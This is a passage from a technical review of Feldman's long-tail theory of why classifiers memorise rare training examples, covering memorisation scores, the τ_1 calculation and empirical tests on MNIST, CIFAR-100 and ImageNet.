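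The assumption that each subpopulation has a single label suits bird photographs better than text. Brown and colleagues instead give each subpopulation its own labelling rule. In one of their tasks, a subpopulation corresponds to a hidden string of bits, an example is a noisy copy of the beginning of the string, and the label is the next bit. Two examples from the same subpopulation can therefore have different correct labels.

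The noisy mixture allows a component to contain more than one label, but it models the labels within a component as random. For example, CivilComments is a dataset of internet comments labelled as toxic or not, and in the training data that Gupta and colleagues use, 40 of the 354 comments about Buddhists are toxic. If these comments formed a single component, each would have an 11% probability of being toxic, and the best prediction would be "not toxic" for all of them. A classifier that uses the text of the comments can do better, because an insult differs from a remark about meditation. Gupta and colleagues split each topic by toxicity before running their experiments, so that every group has only one label.

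**Frequency independent of label.** The model draws the weights and the labels separately, so a singleton's label gives no information about how common its subpopulation is. In CivilComments, the label probably would be informative. For all 18 topics that Gupta and colleagues list, the toxic group is smaller than the non-toxic one, for example 3,111 comments against 6,785 for comments about black people. The topics overlap, so these are not 18 independent observations, but the pattern is clear. If subpopulations follow it too, a singleton labelled "toxic" should get a lower estimated frequency than one labelled "not toxic", and a single formula for all singletons would be wrong for both. Even then, the label would not show which toxic singletons come from subpopulations worth learning.

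Brown and colleagues go further than Feldman by drawing the contents of each subpopulation independently of the others. They admit that this is a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption, but they have not proved this.

### What counts as a subpopulation

Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other under some distance function. Different distance functions can produce very different groups. If the distance is 0 between inputs with the same annotation and 1 otherwise, the subpopulations are the annotated groups. Measuring the distance between images' activations in one layer of a network instead produces clusters that may have no name.

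In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images into clusters, added wrongly labelled images to one cluster at a time, and measured how much accuracy that cluster lost. The five worst-hit clusters lost about 19 percentage points when the clusters were based on raw pixels and 33 when they were based on the fourth layer of a network. This suggests that a network's own representation predicts which images it treats alike better than the pixels do. But the clusters averaged 250 images each (25,000 images in 100 clusters), while Feldman's theory is mainly about subpopulations with a single example in the dataset.

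Annotated groups do not always behave as units. When Gupta and colleagues flipped labels in the smallest groups of CivilComments and of the face dataset CelebA, accuracy on those groups fell by only about 4 and 9 percentage points on average. They conclude that the models did not extend the false labels to the rest of the group. Under the mixture model, these accuracy figures are consistent with each group being either a subpopulation with weak coupling or a collection of smaller subpopulations with strong coupling.

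This ambiguity makes coupling difficult to test. If we define a subpopulation as whatever the learner treats alike, coupling holds by definition and predicts nothing. If we define it by human annotations, coupling is testable, but a failure may only mean that the annotated groups were the wrong ones. A fair test would fix the groups before training, using something other than the network under test. That is awkward for deep networks because they learn their representation from the training data. Adding or removing examples can therefore change the subpopulations, which the mixture model treats as fixed.

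## What it costs to ignore examples seen only once

Feldman's main theorem shows how much a classifier's generalisation error rises for each singleton it fails to fit. Fitting an example means predicting the label it has in the training set. Whether this requires memorisation depends on how well that label can be predicted from the other examples, so Feldman defines memorisation separately.

### The memorisation score

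Suppose a training set contains one kiwi on snow. Researchers train a classifier many times, and in 90% of the runs it labels the photograph "bird". They then take the photograph out and train many more times, and only 30% of the runs get it right. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.6. For a learning algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th example (x_i, y_i), Feldman defines the score as:

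mem(A, S, i) = Pr[ h(x_i) = y_i ] after training on S − Pr[ h(x_i) = y_i ] after training on S without example i

A photo of an ostrich that looks like a hundred other ostriches scores close to 0, because the classifier can learn its label from the others. An example that the classifier gets wrong whether or not it was trained on it also scores 0. The score is high only when the classifier fits a label it could not have predicted from the rest of the data, and Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold for memorisation. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, since a network can have a high score on a photo without storing any of its pixels. Calculating the score exactly would require retraining for every example, so researchers estimate it for real networks.

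The score's average over examples and training sets equals the test error minus the training error, apart from a negligible difference due to training on one fewer example. (Feldman's preprint prints the two errors in the opposite order, which gives the wrong sign.) A classifier with 100% accuracy on the training set and 80% on the test set therefore has an average score of about 0.2. Feldman cites an experiment in which a standard network was trained on ImageNet with completely random labels. It fitted 91% of the labels and got 0.1% of new images right, so its average score was about 0.91.

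Rearranging the definition shows when fitting requires memorisation:

error on x_i after training on S = error on x_i after training without it − mem(A, S, i)

When trained without the photograph, the learner is wrong about the kiwi on snow 70% of the time, so fitting the label perfectly means a score of 0.7. A label can be unpredictable because the other examples carry no information about it, or because it follows a simple rule that would take too much computation to find. The learner has to memorise the label in either case.

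### The cost of one mistake

Theorem 2.3 compares a learner with the best possible one, which gets the same n examples and the same prior knowledge. For singletons, it states:

error(A) ≥ opt + τ_1 × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong)

Here opt is the lowest expected error that any learner could achieve. It is usually well above zero, because some mistakes on unseen subpopulations are unavoidable. The other factor, τ_1, depends only on n and the list of frequencies:

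τ_1 = E[ α² (1 − α)^(n−1) ] / E[ α (1 − α)^(n−1) ]

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once in n examples with probability n α (1 − α)^(n−1). The average of the possible values of α, weighted by this probability, is τ_1, since the factor n cancels. So τ_1 is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once, which Brown and colleagues describe as the probability that a test example comes from that subpopulation.

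The proof is short because labels and frequencies are independent in the model. The expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation is therefore τ_1, whatever its label and whatever else is in the training set, so labelling that subpopulation wrongly adds τ_1 to the expected error. The full theorem adds a similar term, with its own τ_ℓ, for subpopulations that appear ℓ times. The best strategy is to fit every training example and choose the most likely label for subpopulations with no examples. A learner can do this without knowing the list of frequencies.

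This version treats each subpopulation as a single point. The full mixture model multiplies the singleton term by the coupling λ_1, so if λ_1 is 0.8, the theorem guarantees only 80% as much added error.

### Why useless singletons matter too

Feldman's example with two frequencies shows why a good learner has to fit examples that are of little use. Mislabelling the 500 or so examples seen only once from the one-in-a-million subpopulations would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error, while mislabelling the 184 from the one-in-a-thousand subpopulations would add 18.4 points.

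A learner that could tell the singletons apart could ignore the 500 with almost no increase in error. Since it can't, it has to treat all 684 the same way, and each one it gets wrong adds 0.00027 to its error on average. Feldman calculates that a learner that fits only half of the training set will be more than 13 points worse than the optimum.

A learner guided by some standard bounds on generalisation error would ignore every example seen only once. A bound that does not take the frequency list into account must hold even if every singleton is an outlier, and in that case fitting them gains almost nothing. Feldman shows that a learner would fit no singletons if it chose how many labels to memorise using Rademacher complexity, a common measure of how flexible a class of functions is.

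### The calculation for Zipf's law

Feldman's main numerical example has 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the subpopulation at rank i appears about 4,390/i times on average. The most common appears about 4,390 times, the one at rank 439 about ten times, and the rarest has an expected count of 0.09.

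The table gives the expected results, calculated directly from the Zipf frequencies. (Feldman's random draws change them only slightly.)

| Appearances in the training set | Number of subpopulations | Share of training examples | Share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,300 | 0% | 17.0% |
| One | 8,500 | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Two | 2,000 | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Three or more | 2,200 | 74.9% | 70.6% |

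The 8,500 singletons make up 17% of the training set, but their subpopulations hold only 8% of the probability. Dividing 8% by 8,500 gives τ_1, about 0.47/n. This is lower than 1/n, the frequency of each singleton in the training set, because the list contains many more rare subpopulations than common ones, so a singleton is more likely to be a rare one that happened to turn up. τ_1 is still about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation.

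Suppose there are two labels and an independent coin toss sets the label of each subpopulation. The best learner fits every training example and guesses on unseen subpopulations, so it gets half of that 17% of the data wrong, an error of 8.5%. A learner that also guesses on subpopulations seen only once gets half of another 8% wrong, which adds 4 points. With ten equally likely labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so the best learner's error is about 15% and guessing on singletons adds about 7 points.

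Changing the number of subpopulations affects the optimal error more than it affects the error added by guessing on singletons. With 500,000 subpopulations and the same training set, singletons would make up 32% of the examples, and the optimal error with two labels would rise to about 16%. But τ_1 would fall to 0.23/n, so guessing on singletons would still add only about 3.6 percentage points.

### Estimating the unseen mass

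The unseen mass is the total probability of subpopulations with no training examples. In the table it equals the share of training examples that are singletons. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, and it holds for any list of frequencies:

expected unseen mass = sum of α_i (1 − α_i)^n

expected share of singletons = sum of α_i (1 − α_i)^(n−1)

The two sums differ by a single factor of 1 − α_i, which is nearly 1 for any subpopulation likely to be missing or to appear once. The same reasoning links the other rows. The subpopulations of singletons hold about as much probability as the share of training examples that come in pairs, so:

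τ_1 ≈ 2 × (number of subpopulations seen twice) / (n × number seen once)

Anyone who could sort a dataset into its subpopulations could therefore estimate both the unseen mass and τ_1 by counting, without assuming Zipf's law. However, image and text datasets are difficult to sort this way.

### When ignoring singletons costs little

The added error is τ_1 times the number of singletons the learner gets wrong, so it is small if either factor is small. If frequencies fall as 1/i² instead of 1/i, τ_1 is about 0.5/n, slightly higher than under Zipf's law. But a training set of 50,000 examples then has only about 150 singletons, and with two labels, guessing on them adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error.

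Singletons can also be plentiful and still not matter. Feldman's Lemma 2.7 covers distributions with no subpopulation frequencies near 1/n, so every subpopulation is either common enough to appear many times or so rare that it will almost never appear again. If no subpopulation has a frequency between θ and t/n, then τ_1 is at most 2θ, where θ ≤ 1/(2n), t = ln(1/(θβ)) + 2, and β is the total probability of the very rare subpopulations.

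Suppose half the probability lies in subpopulations with frequencies below one in 5 billion, and the rest in subpopulations that each appear at least 25 times on average in 50,000 examples. About half of the training set then consists of singletons, but getting every one of them wrong adds at most 0.002 percentage points to the error rate. Li and colleagues summarise Feldman's assumption as low-frequency subpopulations holding a significant part of the data, such as 5–10%. The lemma shows that this is not enough to make errors on singletons costly, because some of that weight must lie in subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n.

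Lemma 2.6 gives a lower bound on τ_1 of 1/(5n) times the weight of subpopulations with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. For the Zipf example, this bound is only about 0.03/n, roughly a fifteenth of the true value, so the lemma is useful for showing that the effect exists but not for estimating its size.

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) extends the argument to diffusion models, which generate images instead of labelling them. It uses the same τ_1, and not fitting singletons again does little harm when the frequencies are not heavy-tailed.

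More data also reduces the effect if the list of subpopulations stays fixed. Brown and colleagues note that with N equally common subpopulations, a training set whose size is a large enough multiple of N log N will almost certainly contain no singletons. For N = 50,000, about 1.1 million examples would be enough. But larger datasets often include new kinds of examples, so singletons may remain.

### When some labels are wrong

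So far, every label has been correct. With noise, fitting a singleton is worthwhile only if its observed label is still the most likely to be right after taking the other examples into account. Feldman measures this with a confidence margin:

margin = max{ 0, Pr[the observed label is correct] − Pr[the likeliest other label is correct] }

Each singleton that the learner gets wrong adds at least τ_1 times its margin to the expected error. Feldman's preprint has "min" in place of "max", which must be a slip, since the proof works with "max". With "min" the margin could never be positive, and the theorem would show only that no learner beats the optimum.

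Suppose the only two labels are "frog" and "bird", and annotators mislabel 10% of examples. If the other examples provide no evidence about a singleton labelled "frog", the label has a 90% chance of being correct and the margin is 0.8. If they make "bird" 95% likely before the learner sees the label, the chance that "frog" is correct falls to 32%. The margin is then 0, and the learner should predict "bird".

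If the other examples provide no information about a singleton's label, noise at this level reduces the error added by ignoring singletons in the Zipf example from 4 points to about 3.2. The best learner still fits all 8,500 singletons, including about 850 with wrong labels, though its error would be lower if it could find and ignore those 850. Feldman's claim that a learner needs to memorise noisy labels is true only in the sense that it cannot avoid memorising them without also giving up correct ones.

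In a common subpopulation, by contrast, one cassowary labelled "frog" among 400 labelled "bird" is easy to recognise as an error, and fitting it can only do harm. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) likewise describes fitting wrongly labelled examples as lowering accuracy on clean data. The paper uses "memorization" only for fitting wrong labels, so its warnings against memorisation do not contradict Feldman's theorem.

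### Memorising whole examples

A learner can memorise a label without keeping much of the example, but Brown and colleagues construct tasks in which it has to keep nearly all of it.

In the next-bit prediction task, each subpopulation has a hidden string of d bits, and each example shows the string up to a random point. Suppose the only training example from a subpopulation shows the first 600 bits of its string. If a test example stops after 20 bits, the answer is the 21st bit, and if it stops after 400, the answer is the 401st. Because the test example could stop at any point, the learner has to keep all 600 bits.

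For a single subpopulation without noise, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner whose error is within ε of the optimum must retain at least this many bits on average:

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

The first factor is the average length of the example, and h is the binary entropy function, which is 0 at 0 and rises to 1 at one half. At ε = 0.01, the learner has to retain about 86% of the example. With noise, some of the copied bits are wrong, and the learner has to keep them too because it can't tell them apart from the correct ones. Someone who knew the hidden string could then use the model to find out which bits were wrong in that training example, even though this information is useless for prediction.

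Over the whole dataset, a near-optimal model holds an amount of such irrelevant information that grows in proportion to nd, the size of the training set in bits. This result depends on data being scarce. For some of the tasks, much smaller models are nearly as accurate, but a learner needs more examples to find them.

A second task resembles image classification. In each class, a few bits are the same in every example and the rest are random, so a single example does not show which bits are fixed. Brown and colleagues trained logistic regression and neural networks on synthetic data of this kind, then tried to reconstruct the singletons using only the models' outputs. A simple attack that searched for inputs with a high probability of belonging to the target class recovered more than 97% of the bits on average, compared with about half for guessing. The general theorem does not establish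 that an attacker can extract the information efficiently. The experiment provides evidence that this is possible, though only for artificial data.

### A version with overlapping clusters

*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) replaces Feldman's disjoint subpopulations with bell-shaped clusters. For example, a film review's score could be its number of positive phrases minus its number of negative ones. Positive reviews cluster around μ, and the majority of negative reviews, a fraction p, cluster around −μ. The remaining negative reviews praise a film's premise before condemning the film, and they cluster around 3μ.

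A linear classifier can draw only one boundary, so it cannot put both negative clusters on the same side and the positive one on the other. A mixture classifier fits a separate cluster to the minority. If σ is the spread of each cluster and |μ| is the distance of its centre from the origin, the difference between their errors is at least:

(1 − p)/2 − exp( −|μ|² / (2σ²) ), up to an estimation error that shrinks as data are added

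When the clusters are far apart, this bound is close to the share of all reviews that belong to the minority. But at the settings Bolatov and colleagues use in most of their simulations (p = 0.9, |μ| = 2, σ = 1), the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Their separate formulas for the two errors still give about 8% for the linear classifier and roughly 3% for the mixture classifier at these settings.

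Bolatov and colleagues' model supports the claim that the best accuracy requires a flexible enough boundary. This is weaker than their conclusion that it requires memorising rare training examples. The mixture classifier is given p, σ and the arrangement of the clusters, and has to estimate only μ. It can do this from positive reviews alone and then locate the minority, so it doesn't need to have seen a rare example. Their second theorem shows that, at the same settings, the mixture classifier keeps its advantage even if only one negative training example in 80 trillion comes from the minority.

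Their test on real film reviews is closer to Feldman's question. They compared a fully trained language model with a version in which only the final linear layer was trained, and removed the training sentences with the highest estimated memorisation scores. The fully trained model had the lower error at first, and its lead narrowed as more sentences were removed, as the theory predicts. But the effect was small, and after enough removals the difference was no longer statistically significant.

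### Combining rare features

In Feldman's model, memorising one kiwi on snow helps only with other kiwis on snow. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that memorising a rare example can also help with combinations that never occurred in training.

In the linear model, each example contains a few features from a long list, and its label is the sum of those features' coefficients, possibly with noise. Suppose an example with a label of 8 contains several common features whose coefficients add up to 5, plus one feature that appears nowhere else. The coefficient of the rare feature must be 3. If the learner works out from a second example that another rare feature has a coefficient of 4, it can predict 12 for an example that combines both rare features with the same common features.

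Label noise makes this less accurate. The learner attributes all the noise in an example to the feature seen only there, so that feature's coefficient has an error with variance σ², where σ² is now the variance of the noise. For test examples that combine t features seen once, the expected squared error is at most about σ²t.

The argument depends on few training examples containing two rare features at once. When frequencies follow a power law, this requires an exponent above 1 if the labels are exact and above 2 if they are noisy. Zipf's law, which has an exponent of 1, meets neither condition. With an exponent above 2, the total probability of rare features is so small that memorising them hardly changes ordinary test error, and the benefit appears mainly on test examples chosen to contain them.

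Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on sums of three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest digit in training. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results did well on combinations it had never seen, while one that took in all three images at once did much worse. They then added characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with each character appearing exactly once in training. The first type of network could handle test examples with two such characters only if it had memorised the training data. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, prevented memorisation and made the predictions much worse.

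### Harmless or necessary?

Feldman offers the theorem to explain why modern classifiers fit their training data almost perfectly. Research on benign overfitting suggests that we may not need such an explanation. Researchers have proved that some methods can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still approach the lowest possible error as the data grow. If fitting is harmless, networks may do it simply because training drives their errors towards zero, whether or not the data have a long tail.

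Feldman replies that in the problems those proofs cover, methods that do not fit every training example do at least as well, so the proofs cannot explain why the most accurate classifiers fit all their training data. Bolatov and colleagues add that this research typically assumes a single noisy subpopulation in each class, which excludes the rare subpopulations that make fitting useful. Both replies are sound, but they do not show that real networks need to fit their training data. Fitting could be harmless for most examples and necessary for a few, and a training accuracy of 100% does not distinguish the two cases.

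The two explanations predict different results when something prevents a network from fitting its training data. Test accuracy should hold up if fitting is merely harmless, but should fall, mostly on rare kinds, if the long-tail account is right. Arpit and colleagues had found that some training methods made networks worse at fitting random labels without making them less accurate on real ones, which seems to support the first view. Feldman points out that nearly all of those networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly while reaching at most 78% test accuracy, so they were still memorising. A weaker ability to fit random labels went with lower test accuracy only for the two methods that reduced training accuracy to about 97%.

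*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a more direct test on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. When trained with a penalty designed to stop memorisation, an image classifier failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes improved in some cases but not others. This result supports Feldman's account, although that account concerns subpopulations seen only once and these classes can have dozens of images. The classifier may have failed because each class consists of many small subpopulations, or because the penalty interferes with more than memorisation.

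## Testing the theory on trained networks

Nobody can check Feldman's model directly without a list of the subpopulations in a real dataset, but it makes two predictions that can be measured on trained networks. A network should label many training images correctly only because it trained on them, and a good number of these images should each be the reason the network labels some similar test image correctly. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for both effects in three datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 small training photographs each, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

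### Retraining on random subsets

Estimating one image's memorisation score to a standard deviation of 0.1 by leaving the image out and retraining takes about 100 runs. Doing this for all of CIFAR-100 would take 5 million runs. One run took Feldman and Zhang about four hours on a single graphics processor, so the full calculation would take more than 2,000 years on that processor. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, had left out single training images on MNIST and found no statistically significant effect on any test image.

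The shortcut is to train each network on a random 70% of the training set. With 4,000 networks, any given image is in the training data of about 2,800 of them and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks provide estimates for every image at once. For a training image i and any other image z:

influence of i on z = Pr[ h(z) is correct ] among networks trained with i − Pr[ h(z) is correct ] among networks trained without i

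If z is the training image i itself, the influence is its memorisation score. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. They prove a bound on the error of the estimates for t networks that each leave out a fraction p of the data, where p is at most one half:

mean squared error ≤ 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

With p = 0.3, the last term is negligible, and the typical error is at most about 0.035 for 4,000 networks and 0.05 for 2,000.

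However, the estimates come from networks trained on 70% of the data, so they can differ from the true scores, which measure the effect of leaving one image out of the full set. Suppose a training set contains exactly two kiwis on snow, and a network needs to see just one of them to label both correctly. Leaving out one changes nothing, so both have a true score of 0. But among the networks trained without the first kiwi, about 30% also lack the second, so each image gets an estimated score of about 0.3. Some of the images that the method counts as memorised may therefore come from subpopulations with two examples. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2020) complained that the paper never compares its estimates with true leave-one-out scores, even on a small dataset.

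### What the memorised images are worth

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images, or 36%, scored above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has thousands of examples. Images with scores near 0 tended to look typical of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

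In photographs like these, we have to judge by eye whether a high-scoring image is rare. Zhou and colleagues had made the digit 9 rare on purpose in their data, so they could check. They trained 100 networks on random 80% subsets, and the ten 9s with the highest scores all appeared exactly once in the full training set. (Their scores run as high as 80, so they can't be differences between probabilities like Feldman's.)

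Feldman and Zhang then retrained without the memorised images. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images that scored at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. They ran the same comparison on the other two datasets, and describe memorised images as more useful than random ones in general.

The difference of 0.8 points is small for about 410,000 images, but the comparison probably understates how useful the rare ones are. About a third of the randomly chosen images were themselves memorised, so part of the 2.6-point loss comes from them. The memorised images also include mislabelled ones, and removing those should improve accuracy. But removing an image takes away everything the network could learn from it, including features it shares with common images. The experiment therefore shows that memorised images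 are useful, but not that the network has to memorise them to benefit.

### One training image, one test image

The search for pairs was a more specific test. Each pair matched a memorised training image (score at least 0.25) with a test image of the same class on which it had an influence of at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in the pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
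| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most test images in the pairs depend on a single training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations seen once. In most pairs, the two images clearly look alike. MNIST does contain a few pairs, which Carlini and colleagues probably missed because leaving out one image at a time gives too little data for each comparison.

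Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of them, and trained 100 networks with these images and 100 without. Without them, test accuracy fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. By comparison, removing 15,000 random images lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. As expected under the theory, most of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs. Accuracy on those images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points, so removing the training images barely affected accuracy on the rest of the test set.

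This is the best evidence in the paper that networks benefit from memorising, since an image from which the network learned a widely shared feature would have helped with more of the test set. But the networks still got 45% of the affected test images right. In the simplest version of Feldman's model, where other subpopulations carry no information about a label, they would have got about 1% right by guessing among 100 classes. Real subpopulations evidently have a good deal in common with neighbouring ones.

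The training images in the pairs were also chosen because they had a match in this particular test set. They would help less on a new test set, although other memorised images would have matches there.

There are no ImageNet figures for removing only the images in the pairs. If removing them also lowered accuracy on the affected test images by 27 points, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points, roughly a quarter of the loss from removing all the memorised images. The rest of that loss would have to come from influences too weak to count as pairs, or from ordinary learning.

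### Are the pairs near-duplicates?

Another NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the pairs come from the way people collect datasets. If a collection contains several nearly identical photographs and a random split puts one in the training set and another in the test set, memorising the first will help with the second. The reviewer argued that a truly rare training image would be very unlikely to have a match in the test set.

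That is true of any one image, but among thousands of images we should expect some matches. In the Zipf example, with n = 50,000 training examples, a subpopulation seen once has an average frequency τ_1 of 0.47/n, so it has about a 9% chance of appearing among 10,000 test examples. There are 8,500 of these subpopulations, so the expected number of matches is about 800. The count for CIFAR-100, which has training and test sets of these sizes, is 774. The agreement is probably luck, because Feldman chose the number of subpopulations for illustration and a different influence threshold would change the count. Still, a long tail can produce hundreds of matches without any duplicates.

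CIFAR-100, however, has many duplicates. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a network's features to find the training image closest to each test image, and an annotator inspected the closest pairs. They found 891 test images with a duplicate in the training set. Most were the same photograph with changes such as a shift in colour or position, while others were different photographs that a person could tell apart only at a second glance. The cockroach class had the most duplicates, with 33. A standard network misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated test images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set.

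The 891 duplicated images and the 888 test images in the pairs need not be the same. Oranges and apples are also near the top of the list of duplicates, and a network that can recognise an orange anyway gains nothing from having seen a duplicate of it. Feldman and Zhang write that influences above 0.4 almost always come from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences are below 0.4, and most of those pairs are similar images that don't come from the same set of photographs.

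But the strongest pairs contribute more than their share of the benefit. For example, if a fifth of the pairs had an average influence of 0.6 and the rest averaged 0.2, that fifth would provide over 40% of the total. With these invented averages, the benefit from the pairs on CIFAR-100 would be about 1.5 points without near-duplicates, instead of 2.5.

When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates in CIFAR-100 with new images, the error of six architectures rose by 2.73 points on average. This is about as large as the drop in accuracy from removing the images in the pairs, so duplicates could in principle explain much of the CIFAR-100 result. The ImageNet result is better evidence for the theory because near-duplicates are less prominent there, but the pairs cover a smaller part of its test set.

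The same reviewer made a more theoretical objection, questioning why memorisation should have anything to do with the tail. If we removed all the ostriches from a training set, a network would do worse on ostriches, and we could call that memorisation too. Under the mixture model, removing any whole subpopulation, common or rare, hurts accuracy on it. The tail is special only because a subpopulation there can consist of a single image.

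### Telling rare images from mislabelled ones

Rare and mislabelled images both get high memorisation scores, so other measures might help to separate them. Carlini and colleagues compared five ways to rank images by how typical they are. One measures the smallest change to an image that changes a network's answer. Another measures how much a trained network's output for the image changes after further training on different data. Two use a collection of networks, with one measuring how much the networks agree and the other how confident they are. The fifth tests whether a network can still classify the image when its training limits what it can retain about any single example.

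The rankings correlated strongly with one another and agreed with human judgement to some extent. In the human study, 400 people looked at grids of nine random images from one class and picked the best or the worst. For MNIST, 25% of the images they picked as worst were among the 10% that the first measure ranked as least typical. When 50 people saw the same grids, they agreed with one another much more on the worst image (80%) than on the best (27%). Random picking would give 11% agreement.

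The measures disagree on some images. The collection of networks classifies some of these confidently, even though they are easy to push into another class and hard to learn without retaining individual examples. In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, they included shirts that look like dresses or shorts. Carlini and colleagues call such images memorised exceptions, and many are ambiguous or mislabelled. Other images look atypical only on the fifth measure. In MNIST, these included every 1 written with serifs, a valid but uncommon form.

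This is consistent with Feldman's claim that a learner can't tell useful singletons from useless ones. MNIST contains a group of 1s with serifs, so each is evidence that the others belong to a real subpopulation, while a singleton has no similar examples to provide that evidence.

Carlini and colleagues also trained networks on only the most or only the least typical images. With small training sets from CIFAR-10, typical images gave better accuracy, but with more than about 20,000 images, atypical ones did. On MNIST, atypical images were always better, and the 5,000 least typical were enough for nearly 99% accuracy. Unusual images therefore seem valuable under a different measure too, provided the network has enough data to learn the common patterns. Bad labels limit their value. About 10% of the 5,000 least typical images in the harder datasets were memorised exceptions, and adding 10%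 wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 10%.

### Do the scores depend on the network?

We could learn little about the data from lists of memorised images if memorisation scores varied a lot between training runs, so Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 networks. One set gave 1,095 pairs and the other 1,062, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other. Memorisation estimates were more consistent than influence estimates. Three other architectures gave similar results, with larger differences where test accuracy differed more.

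The average memorisation score is approximately training accuracy minus test accuracy. The ImageNet networks reached only about 73% test accuracy when trained on the full training set, because training thousands of better ones would have taken too much computation. A more accurate network that also fits its training data must have a lower average score, so the 32% figure depends on the networks used as well as on ImageNet.

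Most researchers lack the computing power for thousands of training runs, so they use measures of example difficulty that need less computation. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested several of these measures on CIFAR-10 in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. With scores averaged over five runs, the median image's rank shifted by 3–10% of the dataset between one set of runs and another, and 5–20% of images switched between the easier and harder halves. The measures largely agree on which images are difficult, but a ranking of individual images from a few runs is unreliable.

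The architecture also affects the scores. The scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell two families of network apart, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that only a minority of images have scores that don't depend on the model. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), however, reports that its own measure, prediction depth, is highly consistent across training runs and similar architectures. Prediction depth is roughly how many layers an image passes through before the network's answer is settled. These results are compatible, since a measure can correlate well over a whole dataset while many individual images change rank.

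To save time, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset. The earlier layers had already been trained on the images left out of each subset, and placed them close to others of their class. Most memorisation therefore happens before the last layer, in the network's representation of the images.

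### Suppressing memorisation during training

Researchers can also train a network on all the images while preventing it from memorising them. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* gives every training image a second, random label. An extra output layer is trained to predict that label from the network's representation. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the representation contains details that identify individual images. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, it predicted about 70% correctly. The researchers then added a penalty that changes the representation to make the extra layer fail.

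With the best penalty strength, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, although training accuracy fell. The improvement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels in every pass through the data, which suggests that it came from reduced memorisation rather than a side effect of the penalty. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. This happened with two architectures, so the dataset is a more likely cause than the architecture.

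The researchers' explanation is that memorisation helps when a dataset has too few examples to represent its classes well. When they trained on smaller parts of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, even though the networks memorised more. It helped considerably when they added wrong labels to the full dataset. Both results fit Feldman's theory, in which the cost of ignoring singletons depends on how many there are and how likely their labels are to be correct. Duplicates explain part of the harm on CIFAR-100, since the penalty did less damage on the version of the test set without them. (The paper says "train accuracy" here, but the two versions have the same training set, so it must mean test accuracy.)

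The explanation also fits the penalised network's failure to learn ImageNet-LT classes with fewer than 80 training images, but the penalty there was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet. The 80-image threshold may therefore depend more on the penalty's strength than on the data, and the network might have learned some of the smaller classes under a weaker penalty.

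The gain on the full ImageNet also does not show that the network did better without memorising. The researchers penalised only the final representation, and the extra layers they attached elsewhere could predict more random labels from some earlier layers than without the penalty. When they penalised every layer, they suppressed the memorisation they could detect throughout the network, but test accuracy no longer improved.

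The random labels also measure something different from Feldman's score. Across CIFAR-100, the correlation between the two is only 0.08, although repeated measurements with random labels agree closely with one another. Two nearly identical photographs of a rare beetle in the training set would have low memorisation scores, because the network could still learn from one if the other were removed, but it could retain details of both. A penalty on such details may therefore leave intact some of the labels that Feldman's learner has to memorise, while also removing unrelated information.

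## Errors on rare groups that average accuracy hides

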